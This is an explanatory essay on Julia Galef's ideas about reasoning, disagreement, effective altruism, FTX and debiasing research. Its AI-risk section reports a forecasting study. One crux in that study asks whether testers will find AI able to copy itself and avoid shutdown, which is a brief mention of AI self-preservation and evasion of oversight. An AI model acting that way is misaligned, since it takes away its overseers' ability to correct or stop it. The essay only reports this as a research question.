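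Galef also recommends choosing carefully which opponents to listen to. Liberals who turn on Fox News to hear the other side usually come away more hostile, as do conservatives who try NPR, because popular outlets flatter their own audiences. In a passage Kling quotes from her book, she recommends listening to people one likes or respects, who share some of one's premises or a core value and admit uncertainty.

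She gave Greenberg the example of Jerry Taylor, whose job at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was to argue on talk shows that the threat of climate change was overblown. He changed his mind over several years. The conversation that finally persuaded him was with another libertarian, a former hedge fund manager, who described climate change as a risk that investors can't diversify away. Taylor already thought in terms of risk, and he respected the man.

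Taylor's acquaintance had both well-chosen evidence and Taylor's trust, so it is hard to tell from this one case whether the messenger or the argument mattered more. Experiments had found that talking with an AI that offered evidence against a person's particular conspiracy theory lowered belief in it substantially and durably, possibly because an AI seems to belong to neither political side. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) later reported that the beliefs also weakened when people thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that well-chosen evidence can account for much of the effect without any special trust in the messenger.

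By 2021 Galef had become less hopeful about full agreement. Carroll told her that he greatly respects the philosopher David Chalmers but completely disagrees with him about consciousness. They had tried to discuss it rationally, but he didn't think either had changed his mind at all. Galef said that ten years earlier she would have found it less plausible that two perfect scouts could honestly try to settle a partly factual question and fail. She now thought such failures were common, because the scouts' priors affect how they interpret new evidence.

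A theorem supports the more hopeful view. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians who start with identical priors, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates, must give the same estimate. The assumption of identical priors is the doubtful one, and Galef gave it up. She still thinks removing the motive to win helps, and said she had made progress on some disagreements that way. But if honest people can disagree indefinitely, a lasting disagreement is not in itself a sign that either side has a soldier mindset.

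### What she said about AI

Galef said very little about AI in these interviews. In 2017 she gave Wiblin superintelligent AI as an example of a question for her Open Philanthropy project, one where experts disagreed about whether it was on the horizon and how likely it was to turn out well. She also mentioned AI among the causes Open Philanthropy wanted influential people to engage with. When he asked what might change her career direction, she said she might switch to a particular global catastrophic risk if she came to think it was imminent and likely. She didn't name AI, but her answer implies that she didn't yet think any such risk was both.

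Galef told Smith in the Noahpinion interview that the productive debates she hoped in 2021 to resume had covered AI risk, philanthropy, housing reform and other issues. She gave no probability of an AI catastrophe and proposed no policy in any of these passages.

Greenberg's episode also includes the remark that people whose admired friends believe "deep learning is going to take over the world" have a strong motive to believe it too. The transcript attributes this to Greenberg, but it labels two consecutive turns with his name, so a change of speaker may be missing and the remark could be Galef's. It is about fashions in belief and contains no forecast. The topics that Skeptic magazine listed for Galef's conversation with Michael Shermer don't include AI.

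### A longer test on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more thorough version of the exchange Galef had in mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried group, who were experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent general forecasting records, and two were experts on AI.

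For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. As at Galef's dinners, the organisers asked them to understand where they disagreed and to look for cruxes. But these cruxes had to be questions that events would settle, usually by 2030, and each participant had to say in numbers how the answer would change their view.

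The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
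| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap was about a fifth smaller at the end than at the start, but argument was not the only cause. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

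One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In their example of a fairly informative question, a sceptic who starts at 1% moves to about 3.4% if the event happens and about 0.4% if it doesn't, both still far from the worried group's estimates.

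The groups also had different cruxes. The worried group most wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human aims would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be seen seeking power. An answer that mattered to one group often wouldn't have persuaded the other, which supports Galef's concession that double cruxes are rare. Much of what Rosenberg and colleagues found beneath the disagreement resembles Wiblin's brushstrokes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more.

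Galef relied on something like the sceptics' assumption when she misjudged Covid. But that assumption is usually right, so her mistake is not evidence that the sceptics are wrong about AI.

The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which Galef treats as a sign of scout mindset. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study, still disagreed about motives. One argued that the worried group had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while the superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their motives. The study can't settle this because it had no comparison group and its 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed,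 not at random.

Small shifts are also common when scholars with opposing theories do research together. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of answers were that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that no one had, and 41% that it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their theories, but they often learned more about when each one holds. Galef was aiming for something similar when she stopped asking her guests to agree.

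The disagreement about AI risk was still open in 2026, and most of the study's questions will not resolve until 2030. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier forecasting tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This is a reason to trust their short-term forecasts about AI less, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, and progress in many abilities was not a strong crux for either group.

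*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, is closer in approach to Galef's dinners. It sorts the two sides' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, much as she separated the data on depression from the question of what counts as harm.

### Why officials don't try harder to be accurate

Wiblin asked Galef whether research like Tetlock's could improve decisions in government. She thought most of the problem was incentives. Nobody rewards members of Congress for being accurate, and the effects of a policy are so slow and uncertain that it is hard to tell afterwards who was right. People approve or get angry at once, depending on whether the choice looks good. As a rule, she expected strong pressure against accuracy wherever it requires effort or sacrifices popularity now for uncertain benefits later.

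Wiblin objected that about 90% of members win re-election, so they could risk being more honest. Galef replied that they may feel less secure than they are, and that even a safe, well-meaning member would get praise or blame long before anyone knew the results. Wiblin then conceded that a member who stands out too much can lose the party's nomination.

She was more hopeful about the intelligence agencies, although she didn't think they had rewarded accuracy either. Their analysts often made forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. But they don't have to please the public or sound original, as pundits do, and IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence, had paid for Tetlock's work on forecasting. Forecasting tournaments score people on accuracy, which addresses the problem she described. However, they work best on questions with clear answers within a few years, and many policies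 Congress votes on take much longer to judge.

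## What she said about effective altruism and the rationalist community

Near the end of the 2017 interview, Wiblin asked Galef what mistakes effective altruists and rationalists might be making. She first said she was a fan of both communities. She liked their habits of asking what would change their minds and saying how sure they are of a claim. She also thought they were better than most people at taking an argument seriously when its conclusion feels wrong. She then suggested two mistakes, one of which was a side effect of that strength.

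### Trusting a framework too far

Many people in both communities seemed to Galef to trust explicit reasoning too much, especially frameworks such as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. She stressed that not everyone did this, and she didn't want people to rely on intuition alone. But she said that if a conclusion feels wrong or "sketchy", they should try to find out why before acting on it.

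Her example was a utilitarian who works out that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it. They can break it, or they can stop and ask whether their model has left something out. She thought *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, was a good example of what people can find if they stop and ask. Consequentialists, who include utilitarians, judge acts only by their results.

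Christiano still chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he imagines choosing an action, he pretends that his choice causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would make it. Suppose someone has borrowed $1,000 and promised to repay it, and a charity could now make better use of the money than the lender. A borrower who made a simple calculation would give it to the charity. Under Christiano's rule, the borrower also has to consider that a lender who had known this in advance wouldn't have made the loan.

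This doesn't mean always keeping one's word. Christiano says he would probably lie if refusing to answer would reveal a secret, and he treats a broken promise as a harm that other considerations can outweigh. He noticed that the people he knew who took promises most seriously hardly ever made any.

Other people can't really see Christiano's choices in advance, but they judge him by his past behaviour, his reputation, his manner and their experience of similar people. He argues that each of these gives him some reason to act as if they could see his choices. He also thinks that making cheating harder to detect doesn't much reduce the cheater's expected loss. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of noticing that Bob has cheated her, and Bob loses one unit of her trust if she notices. If she has only a 5% chance, Christiano expects her to react about ten times as strongly, partly because people think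 cheating in secret reveals someone's real character. Bob's expected loss is the same in both cases, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10.

That argument is weakest for the worst conduct. Someone who would already lose everything if Alice noticed can't lose ten times as much, so a smaller chance of discovery deters them less. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises a different problem. People find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation, so they may remain suspicious of a person who values integrity only for its results.

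About six years after writing the post, Christiano said that he still broadly endorsed it, but had become more sympathetic to moral norms that he couldn't derive from consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to justify such norms by their consequences had involved some motivated cognition. So by his own account, the revision that Galef admired had relied too heavily on consequentialism.

Galef told Wiblin that she had occasionally seen people break promises in the name of utilitarianism, and had more often seen people endorse doing so as a rule. She still suspected that effective altruists were more honest than people in general. Wiblin said he hadn't noticed many people being dishonest, but he chose his friends and colleagues carefully. He thought this was partly why honesty pays off, since nobody wants to be around people who behave badly. Galef agreed that there were strategic reasons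 to keep promises. But Wiblin's careful choice of company also makes his experience poor evidence about the whole community, and people can avoid someone for being dishonest only after they notice the dishonesty.

Galef gave no test for telling a mistaken conclusion from one that is merely unfamiliar. Many people find it strange to care as much about a stranger abroad as about a neighbour, and effective altruists usually don't see that strangeness as an objection. She told Greenberg in 2021 that clever people can find a seemingly airtight proof that what they wanted to do all along is the rational choice, which suggests a partial test. If she is right, an argument for breaking an awkward promise deserves more suspicion than an argument for giving away one's own money.

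### Growing too fast

Galef's other suggestion was about effective altruism alone, and she was less sure of it. She thought it might be a mistake for the movement to grow so fast and do so much outreach. A political movement benefits from having as many people as possible because it needs votes and money, which anyone can give, while a scientific community has to be selective because it needs high standards of evidence and discussion. She placed effective altruism somewhere between the two and said she didn't know how fast it should grow.

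She gave Wiblin no evidence that newcomers had lowered the standard of discussion. Her contrast may also apply better to different roles within the movement than to the movement as a whole. A donor who gives to charities that someone else has vetted adds money without affecting the research. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had found such donors by advertising on several podcasts, and told Galef that a disproportionate share of the donations came through hers. The people who decide which charities to recommend affect where all that money goes, so the case for being selective about them is much stronger.

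### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had gone into finance to give his earnings away. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. At the trial Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal".

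This resembles the attitude Galef had heard people endorse in 2017. But she hadn't predicted anything like FTX. She had named nobody, and she thought the community was more honest than average. It is unclear how much Bankman-Fried's philosophy explains the fraud, since plenty of people commit fraud without any interest in ethics.

William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, responded that effective altruists had emphasised integrity and common-sense moral limits for years. Critics thought that a movement devoted to doing the most good would always tempt some members to ignore those limits. Both may be right, since Christiano's warning had been public for six years, but members who didn't accept it could ignore it.

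The collapse of FTX is a bigger problem for Wiblin's reassurance that people can protect themselves by choosing carefully whom they associate with. Many experienced effective altruists had trusted Bankman-Fried, and Wiblin had interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast seven months before the collapse.

Bankman-Fried's case is weaker evidence that the movement had grown too fast, although effective altruists argued about that too. He had become involved as a student, several years before Galef's interview. He could discuss the movement's ideas fluently, so a community that admitted only people who reason well would probably have admitted him.

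### What CFAR taught her

At the Center for Applied Rationality, Galef and her colleagues helped people apply principles from cognitive science, economics and philosophy to messy problems in their own lives. She told Greenberg that after several years of this, her early hope that such teaching would be enough seemed naive, and she decided that the main obstacle was a lack of motivation. People on internet forums accuse each other of bias and fallacies all the time, but hardly ever look for the same faults in themselves.

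Galef still thinks knowing about biases matters. She told Carroll that knowledge and thinking skills are like a tool, which people can use either to find out what is true or to defend what they already believe. But her evidence, which comes from watching other people and herself, supports only part of her conclusion. The forum users' behavior shows that knowing about biases isn't enough, but it doesn't show that motivation is the main thing missing or that anyone can teach it.

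The lesson changed what she recommends. In the Noahpinion interview, Smith suggested that Galef's book applies scientists' analytical methods to everyday life. Galef said those methods weren't that central to it. She saw more promise in becoming more self-aware, changing how it feels to be wrong, and joining a community that values scout mindset.

One of her exercises, the conformity test, is useful for people already in such a community. Someone who agrees with a friend or a group's consensus imagines the others saying they were only playing devil's advocate. If the person's own opinion then weakens, they were probably relying on the others more than they realised. That is worth noticing, though it isn't always a mistake, since the others may know more.

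### Whether better judgment lasts

Galef complained to Wiblin that there was perhaps ten times as much research showing that people's judgment is flawed as research on improving it. Most of the studies on improvement told people about a bias and then tested them for it in a contrived experiment the same day. She wanted to know whether training could produce lasting improvements in people's real decisions about their lives and careers. Such studies are slow and expensive, and young scientists who need to publish a lot have little reason to do them, so she hoped an independent funder might pay for them.

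Researchers in the field had made much the same complaint two years earlier in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* The complaint was still largely true in 2021, when the review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* found that most studies tested people just after the training, on the same type of task.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced biases by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. However, every trial had an unclear or high risk of error from the way it was run, and we don't yet know whether the improvement carries over to decisions outside the classroom.

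*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) provides the best evidence of a lasting effect. It compared 113 American undergraduates in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For example, almost every student could see that getting acne the day after eating a candy bar doesn't prove that chocolate causes acne. Once the students had publicly accepted the rule, they spent the rest of the term applying it to harder cases, such as whether capital punishment works. When they broke the rule, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

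The class reduced four of the five biases it addressed. One was honouring sunk costs, which means continuing with something because of money or effort already spent. The students rated how strong a reason a bad argument of this kind gave them to accept its conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others' stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, on new questions, the averages were 1.9 for the trained students and 4.2 for the others.

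Only 94 of the 397 students answered that last survey, and 28 of those 94 had taken the class. The students had also chosen their own classes, and the teacher was one of the researchers. Still, the effect is large, and the method fits Galef's view better than a lecture on biases would. Bishop and colleagues suspect that the method worked partly because students wanted to live up to a rule they had accepted, which is a kind of motivation.

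In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, business students played a training game and worked on a business case an average of 18 days apart, without knowing the two were connected. Those who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed their initial hypothesis. This is closer to real life because nothing reminded the students to use what they had learned.

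*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute training session on more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, whose judgments affect public policy, and on a group of master's students. Both groups became less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis. The study tested them only before and after the session, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. It also had no untrained comparison group, so some of the effect may have come from practice with the questions.

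Two of their other findings support what Galef learned at CFAR. Participants who already knew about cognitive biases did not do measurably better beforehand. After the training, both groups still thought on average that they were less biased than other people.

None of these experiments quite tested what Galef cares about most, which is whether people will avoid a mistake when it favours their own side. One question Bishop and colleagues asked was whether a crime law in Moldova had worked, and few American students will have strongly wanted either answer. People can evidently learn to avoid a mistake and remember how more than a year later, but Galef's question is harder, which is why her book turns to identity.

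### Holding an identity lightly

For Galef, a belief has become part of someone's identity when disagreement with it feels like a personal attack. Politics and religion are the obvious examples, but she told Carroll that people in San Francisco could feel this way about programming languages. The investor and essayist Paul Graham had advised people to keep their identities small by letting as few things as possible into them. Galef loved the advice and tried to follow it by refusing to call herself an effective altruist. When people asked if she was one, she would say no, she was just a big fan who worked with effective altruists, supported them and agreed with their views.

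This became awkward, and she also came to think that publicly identifying with a cause she supported could bring it attention and credibility, and that causes would get nowhere if everyone refused to join them. So she now advises people to hold an identity lightly, which means using the label while keeping some emotional distance from it. She wasn't sure how far this differs from what Graham meant, but she disagreed with how people, including herself, had applied his advice.

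Holding an identity lightly means keeping track of where one's views differ from the group's, and remembering that the label is conditional. Galef told The Jordan Harbinger Show that she calls herself a feminist because the word best describes her beliefs, and would stop if she decided feminism was wrong or harmful. A man she interviewed for the book used to feel compelled to defend feminism whenever he saw someone criticise it online. He still calls himself a feminist, but criticism no longer feels like an attack on him, so he can consider whether it is right.

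Carroll liked labels because they convey a lot of information in one word. A commenter on the episode thought this was the problem, since listeners assume the speaker holds other beliefs associated with the label, whether or not that's true. Galef's method of holding a label lightly changes how the speaker feels about it, but doesn't prevent those assumptions, because listeners can't see how lightly the speaker holds it.

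Galef thinks a lightly held identity also makes activists more effective. She imagines a graph that plots how strongly an action affirms someone's identity against how much it changes the world. Arguing with strangers online strongly affirms identity but changes little. Attacking a group that shares 90% of one's views can feel just as good and harm the cause.

Her main example is the Humane League, an animal welfare group that used to hold showy demonstrations outside the homes of scientists who experimented on animals. A new director, David Coman-Hidy, shifted its focus to farm animals, partly because there are far more of them, and began negotiating with large agricultural companies. Among other things, the group asked them to stop throwing newborn male chicks into grinders, a common practice because males don't lay eggs. Galef said the group had won impressive concessions, although other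 activists resented it for dealing with the enemy.

The Humane League shifted its focus to farm animals and began negotiating with companies. Simple arithmetic supports the first change. The case for negotiating is less certain, because companies may be more willing to talk to a moderate group when angrier ones are protesting outside.

Carroll worried that avoiding tribal feeling could become an excuse for doing nothing. He wants to encourage young people who have just discovered a cause, even if they identify with it completely, because the energy to improve the world often comes from irrational attachments. He thought identifying that way might be a sensible phase, or at least an excusable one.

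Galef replied that people can be passionate about solving a problem without being passionate about defending their tribe. She granted that soldiers have often changed the world. She suspected that scouts do it better, but said she couldn't prove this and didn't know how to design a study to test it. At the least, she wanted to show that a scout can be an effective activist.

The example of The Humane League establishes that smaller claim. But Carroll was talking about where passion comes from, and separating two kinds of passion doesn't show that people can develop one without first having the other. The Humane League started with angry demonstrations and learned to negotiate later, much as Carroll's idea of a phase would suggest.
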